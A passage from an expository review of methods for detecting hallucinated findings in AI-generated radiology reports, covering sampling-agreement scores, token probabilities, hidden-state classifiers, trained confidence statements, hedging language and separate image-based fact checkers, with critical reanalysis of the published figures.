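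Automatically deleting the flagged sentences did little to improve the drafts. For MedVersa, the precision of RadGraph entities, measured against the reference reports, rose from 0.379 to 0.395, but recall fell from 0.275 to 0.256.

### Replacing the judge with a metric

Using GPT-4 to count how many drafts support a statement is slow and expensive. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses GREEN and RadGraph instead. Its method, SCUQ-RRG, developed mainly at Boston University, generates ten extra drafts at temperature 1 and scores both the report as a whole and each sentence.

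For the report score, GREEN compares the original draft *r* with each of the *N* extra drafts *d*₁ … *d*_N as if the extra draft were the reference:

*U*(*r*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ (1 − GREEN(*r*, *d*ₙ))

For the sentence score, RadGraph extracts the set of entities *g*(*s*) from a sentence *s*, each with its label. It does the same for each extra draft, and the score is the average share of the sentence's entities that the extra drafts lack:

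*u*(*s*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ (1 − |*g*(*s*) ∩ *g*(*d*ₙ)| / |*g*(*s*)|)

The vertical bars mean the number of entities in a set, and ∩ means the entities that two sets share. Take the sentence "small left pleural effusion", which has four entities, and five extra drafts:

| What the extra draft contains | Matching entities | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion | 4 | 0 |
| Small left pleural effusion, unchanged | 4 | 0 |
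| Large right pleural effusion | 2 | 0.5 |
| Clear lungs, no mention of an effusion | 0 | 1 |
| No left pleural effusion | 2 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 2, so the uncertainty is 2/5, or 0.4. The last row shows a weakness, since that draft contradicts the sentence but still counts as half support because "left" and "pleural" match. Under RadFlag's rules, GPT-4 should find support in the first three drafts and none in the last two.

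The report score can be used to identify worse drafts. When Wang and colleagues rejected the 20% of RaDialog drafts with the highest uncertainty, the average GREEN score rose by 10%, from about 0.29 to about 0.32. The average rose by 9.2% for a second generator, which the CheXpert Plus researchers trained on MIMIC-CXR.

This test used GREEN both to score uncertainty and to measure report quality, which favours the method. The correlation between uncertainty and quality was −0.53 when quality was measured with GREEN, compared with −0.39 for a simple baseline that measures shared wording. With RadCliQ, a metric that combines wording and RadGraph overlap, the correlations were −0.41 and −0.37, so most of the advantage disappeared. The correlation with GREEN was −0.68 for normal examinations but only −0.08 for those with a pneumothorax, which made up about 1% of positive cases in the training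 data.

The best-known figure from this work, 82.9%, is the share of RaDialog drafts in which the sentence with the highest uncertainty was also the sentence with the lowest RadGraph precision. A sentence's RadGraph precision is the share of its entities that also appear in the reference report. Even a draft with no errors has a lowest-precision sentence, so the figure does not measure the accuracy, precision or recall of the flags. Some matches are also automatic, because the method gives both the maximum uncertainty and the minimum precision to any sentence in which RadGraph finds no entities, such as "The patient is status post sternotomy".

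Wang and colleagues also looked at invented comparisons with earlier scans. They searched drafts for 43 pieces of text that usually signal a comparison. As they rejected more of the uncertain drafts, these became rarer in the remaining ones, while rejecting drafts at random made no difference. One plausible reason is that without an earlier scan, the input doesn't show whether an effusion is "unchanged" or "improved", so the drafts vary. But sampling is hardly necessary for this error, because if the generator had no earlier scan, the search alone would find most of the invented comparisons.

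### Grouping short answers by meaning

Discrete semantic entropy, a related method, was developed for questions with short answers. The model answers the same question many times, software groups answers that mean the same thing, and the score measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. If *P*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*, then

DSE = −Σ *P*(*C*) log₁₀ *P*(*C*), summed over all groups

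Fifteen identical answers give a score of 0, and fifteen different ones give the maximum, 1.18. A split of 12 and 3 gives 0.22, and a split of 9, 3 and 3 gives 0.41.

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 706 questions about medical images, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both since superseded. A medical student checked the answers, and two senior radiologists settled the uncertain cases. GPT-4o answered 51.7% of all questions correctly. After the researchers rejected every question with a score above 0.3, 334 questions remained, and GPT-4o answered 76.3% of them correctly.

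Much of that gain comes from how the filter changed the mix of questions. It kept most of the easy ones, such as which type of scan the image came from, and rejected 114 of the 125 that asked about an abnormality. If GPT-4o's accuracy on each type of question had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised its overall accuracy to about 69%. Abnormality questions are the most similar to writing a report, and GPT-4o answered 4 of the remaining 11 correctly. With GPT-4.1, the filter kept 31 abnormality questions and the model answered 3 correctly, a slightly lower rate than without the filter.

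The method doesn't transfer directly to whole reports. Two drafts with ten findings each will almost always differ in some detail, so a strict comparison would put nearly every draft in its own group and give every image a high score. A loose comparison would make all the drafts look alike, because long reports share so much normal text. A single score for the image also doesn't identify which sentence the radiologist should check. RadFlag and the sentence score in SCUQ-RRG therefore check each sentence for support anywhere in the other drafts, which also works when the drafts list their findings in a different order.

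### Errors that recur in every draft

Sampling measures how consistently a model makes a statement. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake looks certain.

RadFlag's threshold for MedVersa shows how quickly this becomes a problem. A statement is flagged if fewer than six out of ten extra drafts support it. If each draft independently supports the statement with some fixed probability, the chance of a flag is as follows.

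| Chance that one draft supports the statement | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 30% | 95% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

The calculation is the same for true and false statements, so extra drafts don't help catch a false statement that most drafts support. With 100 drafts and a threshold of 60, the chance of flagging a statement with 70% support falls from 15% to about 1%.

Models seem to repeat the same error across drafts often. RadFlag leaves a MedVersa sentence unflagged only if at least six of the ten other drafts support it, and it left 72% of the wrong sentences unflagged. Some of those had only partial support, or were normal statements that the other drafts didn't contradict, so the true share of repeated errors is lower than 72%. Wang and colleagues found that the sentence with the lowest uncertainty had the highest RadGraph precision in only 59.1% of RaDialog drafts,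 which they attribute to hallucinations that the model states consistently. In the question-answering test, GPT-4o wrongly described one image as a "noncontrast MRI" so consistently that the filter accepted the answer.

A model can repeat the same false finding across drafts if its training strongly biased it toward that finding. Merlin, the abdominal CT report generator, reported a removed uterus in most patients, and would probably repeat the claim in most drafts for any one of those patients.

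Drafts from several generators could expose such habits, but only if the generators make different mistakes. Wang and Li measured how much the errors of their six models overlapped using the phi coefficient, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.82, with an average of 0.46. The highest value was for Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, which come from different developers, so using models from different developers does not guarantee independent errors.

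Sampling can also cast doubt on true findings. If a fracture is faint, the generator may mention it in only three drafts out of ten, and RadFlag would then probably flag it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *CCS*, where they used agreement to choose the best of eight drafts. Drafts agree most easily on what is absent, so the one closest to the consensus tends to leave abnormalities out, an effect they call silence bias. When they measured agreement with CheXbert's 14 labels, the chosen drafts had an F1 of 0.446, slightly below the 0.452 of a single draft picked without any comparison. Using a measure of similarity learned from X-rays and their reports raised the F1 to 0.471. A radiologist should therefore look at the image again before deleting a flagged abnormality, because the few drafts that mention it may be right.

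### Newer generators and other scans

The RadFlag and SCUQ-RRG results date from 2024. In June 2026, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, tested RadFlag and semantic entropy on MIMIC-CXR with four other models. The AUROCs were barely above guessing:

| Model that wrote the reports | RadFlag | Semantic entropy |
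|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-3B | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.53 | 0.55 |

These figures warrant caution because the researchers were promoting a rival detector, no clinician checked the labels GREEN supplied, and two of the four generators are small general-purpose models. The rival detector, which tests statements against the image, scored only 0.57 to 0.64 on the same data, so noisy labels may have lowered every method's score.

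Even so, the results are closer to the original ones than they look. If RadFlag's yes-or-no flag is used as the score and ties count as half, the 2024 figures correspond to an AUROC of 0.61 for MedVersa and 0.58 for RaDialog. The full count from 0 to 10 probably contains a little more information than the flag. The 73% precision does not show strong ranking, because it depended on a high flagging threshold and on a generator that got 37% of its sentences wrong. If only 5% of sentences were wrong, precision would fall to about 20% at the same recall and false-alarm rate.

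Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, ran the largest of the recent sampling studies, with 13 generator configurations and 32 drafts per image. They were deciding which findings to include in a report, but their results also help interpret how many drafts mention a finding. A finding that appears in 60% of drafts does not have a 60% chance of being present, because the count measures only how often the generator writes it.

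A majority rule accepts a finding if more than half of the drafts mention it. On MIMIC-CXR, tuning this threshold separately for each generator raised the average F1 per finding by 0.064 and improved all 13 configurations. This average gives rare findings the same weight as common ones. On IU-Xray, another public collection of chest X-rays, the same kind of tuning raised this average by 0.055 but lowered the F1 for all findings pooled together by 0.142. A threshold that suits rare findings can therefore make overall results worse, and a threshold tuned on one hospital's images may not work well on another's.

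Evidence from other kinds of scan is thinner. *Trust It or Not* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a forerunner of this approach, covered CT reports on COVID-19 patients as well as chest X-rays. Its method produces different reports from the same image by randomly switching off parts of the network on each run, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and then compares the reports by meaning. This requires access to the model itself, so a hospital could not use it on a generator available only through a company's website or interface.

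The tests of semantic entropy included CT, MRI and angiography, but the model saw a single image that someone had already selected as informative. Wienholt and colleagues describe this as a best case, because a real CT or MRI examination has many slices and the model must find the relevant one. Even then, the stricter filter left GPT-4o with 5 of 60 CT questions, and it answered one of them correctly.

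### Cost and the choice of judge

Each extra draft takes about as much computing as the original, but the benefit levels off fairly soon. Wang and colleagues saw little improvement beyond seven extra drafts, and the CCS experiments used eight as a compromise between quality and computing.

Comparing the drafts can cost more than writing them. In the semantic entropy test, GPT-4o wrote 15 short answers per question and then checked every pair in both directions, for a total of 15 × 14 = 210 checks. This cost about $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for the checks. If all the checks ran at once, the process took about six seconds. *HEDGE* (2025) notes that the number of checks grows with the square of the number of answers, and offers a cheaper alternative that groups answers by their vector representations.

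For whole reports, Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 would need 27 seconds per comparison and 675 seconds to check one draft against five others. This estimate assumes 2024 speeds and comparisons run one after another. RadFlag makes fewer calls by giving GPT-4 all ten extra drafts at once, so a typical seven-sentence MedVersa draft needs seven calls. Even with newer models, *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still lists heavy computation and repeated errors among the drawbacks of sampling.

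A judge model that needs less compute may make more mistakes. General entailment models, trained on everyday text, often miss fine distinctions in radiology reports, so the Boston University group used GREEN and RadGraph instead. The semantic entropy test used the same model to write the answers and to group them. If that model wrongly treats two diagnoses as equivalent, it groups them together, and the score falls even though the answers disagree.

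## Confidence taken from the model that writes the report

The calculation that produces the first draft already contains some of the information that sampling gets from extra drafts, and reading it takes very little extra computing. Researchers use three sources of this information.

| Source | What the detector uses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | The probability the generator gave each token it wrote | The generator's probability output |
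| Hidden states | Lists of numbers that the network computes internally for each token | The inside of the running model |
| Stated confidence | A number that the generator writes along with its draft | The text only |

Proprietary models don't offer enough access for the first two methods, as Wienholt and colleagues note, so a hospital that buys a generator would depend on the vendor to build them in. Stated confidence works with any generator that follows instructions. But it carries no theoretical guarantee, according to *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), and the number may reflect the instruction to give one more than real uncertainty.

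### Word probabilities

One simple uncertainty score is the entropy of a sentence's tokens. It uses the formula for discrete semantic entropy, but with natural logarithms and with the probabilities of the possible next tokens instead of the shares of answers.

Suppose the generator is writing the size of an effusion and gives "small" and "tiny" a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is 0.69. For the side, it gives "left" 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the entropy is 0.33. The harmless choice between two near-synonyms looks more uncertain than the choice of side, which matters far more to the patient.

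Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ReXTrust*, tested entropy on drafts by MedVersa, one of the two generators in the RadFlag study, and obtained an AUROC of 0.736. Claim-conditioned probability, a score meant to discount differences in wording that don't change the meaning, did worse, at 0.654.

Low entropy can mislead too, because radiologists' stock phrases make some words almost certain whatever the image shows. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) addresses this problem for short answers to questions about medical images. Its method scores the same answer with and without the image, then combines the variation in the token probabilities with how much the image changed the score.

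For yes-or-no questions, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probability of "yes" as the first token. This is difficult with models that reason before they answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) gives no confidence score for DeepSeek-R1-7B because the model's first token belongs to its reasoning.

### Hidden states and ReXTrust

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a new vector for that token, called a hidden state. Hardy and colleagues trained a small classifier, ReXTrust, to use MedVersa's hidden states to recognise hallucinated findings. ReXTrust works in five steps.

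1. Software splits the draft into single claims. "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" becomes three findings.
2. For every token in a finding, ReXTrust takes the hidden state from layer 16, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Later layers gave little or no improvement.
3. It compresses each vector to 1,024 numbers and adds a code for the token's position.
4. A self-attention module updates each token's vector using the other tokens in the finding, so that "right" and "pneumothorax", for example, affect the score jointly.
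5. ReXTrust averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a risk score between 0 and 1.

GPT-4o produced the training labels by comparing each finding with the reference report. Partially supported findings were labeled as errors, as in the RadFlag study.

All the images came from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR. Hardy and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,923 examinations of 231 patients and tested it on 424 examinations of 58 other patients.

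| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Similarity of hidden states across several drafts | 0.603 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Word probabilities | 0.654 |
| UniHD | Separate models that gather evidence | 0.657 |
| Entropy | Word probabilities | 0.736 |
| RadFlag | Agreement between drafts | 0.800 |
| ReXTrust without self-attention | Hidden states of one draft | 0.868 |
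| ReXTrust | Hidden states of one draft | 0.875 |

The self-attention module adds very little, so most of the gain must come from the hidden states and the training labels. The labels give ReXTrust an advantage over entropy and RadFlag, which aren't trained on examples of MedVersa's errors. ReXTrust's 95% confidence interval is 0.862 to 0.888, but the true uncertainty may be larger because the test set has only 58 patients, with about seven examinations each.

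RadFlag's AUROC of 0.800 is also much higher than the 0.61 implied by its original yes-or-no flags for the same generator. Hardy and colleagues scored individual claims instead of sentences and presumably used the full count of supporting drafts. These differences make AUROCs from separate studies hard to compare. Adding RadFlag to ReXTrust, with a weight of 0.2, raised the AUROC only to 0.882.

On clinically significant findings alone, ReXTrust reached 0.896. GPT-4o sorted findings into four groups: emergencies, findings that need non-urgent action, insignificant findings and everything else. The first two groups counted as significant. GPT-4o sorted normal statements by the abnormality they ruled out, so "no pneumothorax" went in the emergency group.

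One clinician checked 60 of these decisions, 15 from each group. The clinician moved 8 of the 30 less important findings into the significant groups and none of the 30 significant findings out of them. GPT-4o therefore probably rated some significant findings too low, but those it rated significant seem well chosen.

This definition is based on the subject of the finding, however small the error. A slightly wrong pneumothorax size in a draft counts as a hallucination in a significant finding even if it wouldn't change the patient's treatment. The 0.896 therefore doesn't measure how well ReXTrust catches errors that are clinically significant in the usual sense.

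ReXTrust's accuracy also varies widely by type of finding. Hardy and colleagues looked at significant findings with risk scores in the top or bottom quarter, where the detector should be most accurate. It correctly classified 91% of those that mentioned pneumonia, 89% for edema and 84% for pleural effusion, but only 62% for pneumothorax and 58% for tubes.

### Moving the detector to another generator

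Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) retrained ReXTrust on drafts by MAIRA-2 in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*. ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.819 on 1,465 test sentences, about half of them wrong. A small network that used 13 statistics per sentence, mainly the averages and extremes of word probabilities and entropy, scored 0.701. This ranking matches the original study, although the labels came from RadNLI, a radiology entailment model that was 80% accurate on its own test set.

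When the MAIRA-2 version of ReXTrust was applied without retraining to drafts by a different generator, CheXagent-8B, its AUROC fell to 0.411, which is worse than guessing. It classified every sentence as correct, yet its accuracy was still 80.5% because about four-fifths of the sentences were correct.

This failure is unsurprising because each network develops its own internal representations during training, so a pattern that accompanies errors in one model may mean something else in another. Thomas and colleagues were presenting a rival detector that uses only text, but their result is consistent with how ReXTrust works. A company would need to retrain a detector like ReXTrust for each generator, and probably after each major update. ReXTrust was originally trained on fewer than 2,000 examinations, so retraining is probably feasible if reference reports are available.

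Ranking sentences well also did not help identify bad reports. When Thomas and colleagues averaged ReXTrust's sentence scores and rejected the worst fifth of MAIRA-2's drafts, the CheXbert F1 of the remaining drafts fell from 0.329 to 0.325. Rejecting drafts by entropy lowered CheXbert F1 to 0.314 but raised RadGraph F1 slightly, from 0.222 to 0.226.

### Training a generator to state its confidence

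A model's stated confidence is close to useless without special training. Wang and Li report that five of their six models invented findings on normal chest X-rays with near-perfect confidence. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, March 2026) describes ConRad, a reinforcement learning method meant to improve stated confidence. ConRad uses a small version of MedGemma, an openly available medical model. The model rates its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, either once for the whole report or after each sentence, and the researchers divide that number by 10.

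During training, the generator produces several outputs for the same X-rays. Each output earns a reward, and the training makes the outputs with higher rewards more likely. For a sentence with stated confidence *p*, the reward is based on the logarithmic score

*f* ln *p* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *f* is 1 if the reference report supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. The best possible score is 0, and a confident mistake costs a great deal. If the true chance of support is 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 ln *p* + 0.4 ln(1 − *p*):

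| Stated confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | −0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.98 |

The expected reward is highest when the generator states the true chance. The slope of the curve, 0.6/*p* − 0.4/(1 − *p*), is zero only at *p* = 0.6, and the same calculation works for any other true chance. A simpler reward could encourage exaggeration. If the reward were *p* for a correct sentence and 1 − *p* for a wrong one, the expected reward would be 0.4 + 0.2*p*, and the generator would do best by always stating 1.

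For a whole report, the draft's GREEN score replaces *f*. A stated confidence of 0.3 is then a prediction that the draft will score 0.3 on GREEN, not a 30% chance that it has no errors.

ConRad applies the training loss only to the tokens that express the confidence. Otherwise, the generator could get higher rewards by writing only safe statements, such as "no pneumothorax", for which high confidence is usually right. The average GREEN score of the drafts barely changed during training, from 0.257 to 0.252. But the same model scored 0.283 when it wasn't asked for a confidence number, so the request itself had already lowered the score.

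### How ConRad compares with other confidence scores

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared ConRad with six alternatives for scoring whole reports from MIMIC-CXR. Sequence probability is the average probability of the draft's tokens. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "true" when asked whether its finished draft is true. Self-consistency measures agreement between several drafts. The trained probe is a small network that predicts the GREEN score from hidden states, similar to how ReXTrust scores single findings. In the last two methods, the model is prompted for a numerical confidence score, either with no training or after supervised training on reports paired with their GREEN scores.

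| Method | Expected calibration error (lower is better) | Correlation with GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.642 | 0.136 |
| Sequence probability | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| Self-consistency | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| P(True) | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| Trained probe | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

ConRad scores best in both columns, but its confidence intervals overlap with those of the trained probe. The choice between them may depend on access to the model. A probe needs the hidden states every time it scores a draft, while ConRad needs the weights during training, after which the confidence score appears in the text.

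The calibration results are less impressive than they look. ConRad's drafts have an average GREEN score of 0.252, so a model that stated 3 out of 10 for every draft would have a calibration error of about 0.05. That is less than half of ConRad's error, but the constant score would not help a radiologist choose which drafts to check. Sequence probability has a large calibration error partly because token probabilities and GREEN scores are on different scales. The correlations are more useful for comparing the methods, but even ConRad's 0.431 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in GREEN.

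Individual sentences were harder to assess, but ConRad still raised the AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633 and lowered the calibration error from 0.438 to 0.239. This comparison included only the two other versions of stated confidence, so it is unclear whether ConRad would beat word probabilities or a probe at flagging sentences.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also removed sentences with low stated confidence and measured how many of the remaining ones the reference reports supported.

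| Stated confidence of sentences kept | Sentences | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,317 | 42% |
| 6 or more | 4,634 | 47% |
| 8 or more | 2,106 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

Precision rises at each step, but even at the maximum confidence about a third of the sentences lack support. Keeping only those 53 sentences also lowered the GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, because it removed correct findings along with wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging uncertain sentences for review instead of deleting them.

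As a rough estimate from the same counts, flagging every sentence scored below 6 would mark 27% of the text, with a precision of about 72% and a recall of about 33%. Flagging everything below 8 would raise recall to about 75%, but it would mark two-thirds of the text, and precision would fall to about 65%. That is only slightly higher than the 58% of all sentences that lacked support, so flags at that threshold would do little to help a reader find the unsupported ones.

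ConRad's reward doesn't measure whether the confidence depends on the image. A generator could improve its reward just by learning that its sentences about tubes are often wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) addresses this problem for questions about medical images. Its training method uses four test conditions to separate reliance on the image from language habits, and one part of the training loss uses the differences between the conditions.

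### Other data and clinicians' ratings

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested whether ConRad's training carried over to a different image collection by applying it to IU-Xray without further training. The calibration error was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained version. This is encouraging, but the comparison did not include a ranking measure, and as the 3-out-of-10 example shows, a low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the scores separate good drafts from bad ones.

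Three raters also judged 50 reports, scoring each sentence from 1 (reject) to 5 (accept). For each report, Bani-Harouni and colleagues calculated the average score over all sentences and raters, and checked whether a majority of raters had given every sentence at least 4.

| Clinicians' measure | Version | Rank correlation | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | No training | 0.069 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
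| | ConRad | 0.268 | 0.644 | 0.099 |
| Every sentence acceptable | No training | −0.036 | 0.489 | 0.842 |
| | ConRad | 0.103 | 0.610 | 0.220 |

ConRad's report scores did better than the untrained version's on every measure, but their agreement with clinicians' judgement was modest, with AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.610. With 50 reports, the margin of error is at least 0.15 in either direction, so neither AUROC rules out guessing. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgement, which is a stronger conclusion than these figures support.

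### The confidence score in Harrison.Rad 1.5

Harrison.ai, the company with the third FDA breakthrough designation, published a different approach in July 2026. Its model, Harrison.Rad 1.5, drafts reports on X-rays of most parts of the body and on mammograms. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, compute its confidence from three signals inside the network, all taken at the last token of an answer:

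- **Attention entropy**, which is high when the model spreads its attention (the weights it gives to other tokens) widely.
- **Disagreement between attention heads**, the parallel units that each distribute attention in their own way.
- **Instability of the hidden state**, measured by how much the length of the vector varies from layer to layer.

The uncertainty *U* is a weighted sum of the three, and the confidence is 1 − *U*, limited to between 0 and 1. The software displays it as high, medium or low.

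One correction adjusts for attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. They make attention look focused, which inflates the confidence score. The software removes them, rescales the remaining attention and displays the score before and after. The change is small in the published examples. For a chest X-ray with a mass in the left upper lobe, the correction lowered the confidence from 0.81 to 0.79.

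Mall and colleagues call the score uncalibrated, and they tested it only on a handful of worked examples. The score stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 through a four-question conversation about a broken ankle. It dropped to 0.76 for one of Wilhelm Röntgen's 1890s X-rays of a hand, although the answer was correct. When they gave the model a synthetic chest X-ray with an apple inside the chest, it identified the apple as a left breast prosthesis, and its confidence stayed high when they challenged the answer. These examples don't show whether wrong answers generally get lower scores. Testing that would require calculating AUROC or a similar measure on a large set of labelled answers.

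In another experiment with the same model, on chest X-rays with marked abnormalities, the region that most influenced the model matched the marked area in 90.2% of cases, but only 61.2% of its answers were correct. This suggests that a model can focus on the right place and still be wrong, which gives some reason to doubt the attention entropy score. However, Mall and colleagues measured influence on the answer, which is not the same as attention entropy. The score also covers a whole answer, so it would not identify the one doubtful finding in a draft with ten.

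### Hedging words

Many drafts contain phrases such as "possible pneumonia" or "may represent atelectasis". The generator learned these phrases from radiologists, who use them to express doubt about a patient, so they don't necessarily reflect the generator's own confidence.

Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, studied hedging in 1,473 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. Of the 14,049 findings, 2,066 (about 15%) were tentative. The most common hedges were "or", "likely" and "may". To rank 42 hedges by certainty, they had four language models compare example sentences in pairs and combined the results with a ranking system designed for competitive games. They then converted each tentative finding's place in the ranking into a probability.

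Six doctors compared 50 pairs of hedges and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average (range 66% to 86%). A general practitioner, one of the readers radiologists write for, agreed least often. Rabaey and colleagues also point out that "probably pneumonia" conveys a different level of certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history", so a fixed list of words and percentages would be unreliable even for reports by radiologists.

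An AI draft can include a hedge when the model's confidence is high and omit one when it is low. A generator may give "possible" a probability of 0.95 before "pneumonia" because radiologists often put the words together. It may also write "left pleural effusion" without a hedge after giving "left" a probability of only 0.55. A high ConRad score for the sentence "possible pneumonia" would mean that the reference report probably supports that cautious statement, not that the patient probably has pneumonia.

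*UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses hedges to make a report generator look at the image again. The researchers first trained the generator on phrases containing words such as "may" and "likely", with each phrase linked to a region of the X-ray. For the next stage, they edited about 2,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, adding a hedge and an instruction to re-examine the linked region wherever a sentence matched one of the phrases. The resulting model scored higher than its closest competitor on CheXbert and RadGraph metrics. Those metrics measure agreement with the reference report, so they don't show whether the model hedges more often when it is wrong. The hedges in its training data came from radiologists' phrases and the researchers' editing rule, neither of which depended on the model's own errors.

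## Separate models that check each sentence against the image

Sampling and confidence scores both depend on the model that made the mistake. If a report generator has learned to report an effusion whenever an X-ray looks a certain way, it will repeat the false effusion in extra drafts and assign high probabilities to the words describing it. A checker is a separate model that receives a finished statement and predicts whether it is true, usually from the image. It is also trained on a different task. Stock phrases help a generator predict the next word, but a checker can learn from the same phrase paired with many images, some where it is true and some where it is false, so that the wording alone doesn't indicate whether the phrase is true.

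A separate checker helps less if it fails on the same images as the generator. Suppose a generator gets 20 of 100 statements wrong, and a checker misses 30% of false statements in general. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the generator's errors, 6 errors get through, but if it misses 70% of this generator's errors, 14 do. The two models are likely to fail together when they learned from the same reports, with the same omissions, or when both shrink the image so much that the thin line of a small pneumothorax disappears.

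Building the checker into the generator makes overlap between the two even more likely. *CogRad* (2026) describes a generator with a verifier that scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and can have low-scoring sentences rewritten up to twice. If such a verifier uses the same image features as the generator, it can't recover anything those features leave out.

### Real and altered sentences

A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, later joined by IBM Research, has developed one line of checkers since 2023. Mahmood, Machado Reyes and colleagues describe the original version in *Fact-Checking of AI-Generated Reports* (2023). They took 2,557 chest X-ray reports from Indiana University and made three false versions of each. They added a sentence about a finding the report didn't mention, swapped one finding for another, or reversed a finding, so that "there is pneumothorax" became "there is no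 pneumothorax".

An encoder called CLIP turned the image and the sentence into 512 numbers each. A simple classifier took all 1,024 numbers and labeled the sentence "real" or "fake". It was right for 84.2% of test sentences, with an AUROC of 0.87. About 72% of those sentences were real, so labeling every sentence real would have been right about 72% of the time. Most of the mistakes involved complex sentences with modifiers and negations.

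Mahmood and colleagues then ran the checker on 198 machine-written reports, deleted every sentence it classified as fake, and measured whether the remaining text was closer in meaning to the radiologist's report. It was closer in 60 cases, further away in 83 and unchanged in 55. They report a 16.1% improvement because they count unchanged reports as gains: (60 + 55 − 83)/198. If only the closer reports count as gains, the result is −11.6%. The measure compares general meaning, not clinical accuracy, so this result doesn't prove that the deletions did harm. But deleting a whole sentence also deletes any true findings in it.

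### Adding a location

The next version, described in *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports* (Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues, 2024), works on single findings. Software reduces each sentence to a short code, such as "yes, edema", and draws boxes around 36 anatomical regions of the X-ray, so that every true finding has a box. The researchers made about 27 million fake findings from 1.6 million real ones by reversing the finding, moving its box to a place where the same finding occurs in other patients, or substituting a different finding.

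The network takes the image and the coded finding and returns five numbers. Four describe a box (its starting point, width and height, as fractions of the image), and the other is a truth value, 1 for a real finding and 0 for a fake one. In one training example, the box for the edema starts at (0.14, 0.13) and is 0.72 wide and 0.56 high, and the truth value is 1. For the reversed finding, "no edema", all five numbers are 0.

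The network does not receive the location stated in the draft. Software checks that location afterwards by comparing the box of the region named in the draft with the box the network predicts, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1, two equal squares offset by half their width score 0.33, and an effusion placed in the wrong lung scores close to 0. The score for the whole report combines this overlap with the share of findings that the network classifies as real.

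With this design, a true finding and a copy with its box moved give the network the same input, the image and the text "yes, edema", but one is labeled true and the other false. Training on these pairs can't teach the network to reject a wrong location, and it may make the network less likely to accept true findings.

Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, kept essentially the same network and added a comparison with the boxes drawn by MAIRA-2. The table also shows how many of the examples in each dataset are fake, calculated from their counts.

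| Dataset | Share of fakes | Accuracy | Checker's IoU | MAIRA-2's IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome (gold) | 85% | 92% | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| MS-CXR | 92% | 94% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 87% | 92% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| VinDr-CXR | 73% | 90% | 0.49 | 0.42 |

If the test sets have the same mix, a checker that labeled everything fake would be right 73% to 92% of the time. The accuracy on MS-CXR would then be barely better than this baseline, and the result on VinDr-CXR would be more convincing.

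The best-known figure from the 2025 paper is a concordance of 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement, between the checker's average error scores and those based on the ground truth, across seven generators and four datasets. For XrayGPT on Chest ImaGenome, for example, the checker's average was 0.622 and the true one was 0.626. Averages can match even when individual verdicts are wrong. If a checker misses ten false findings and rejects ten true ones, the share it judges real still equals the true share. The 0.997 suggests that the checker can rank generators, but it doesn't show that a radiologist could rely on an individual flag.

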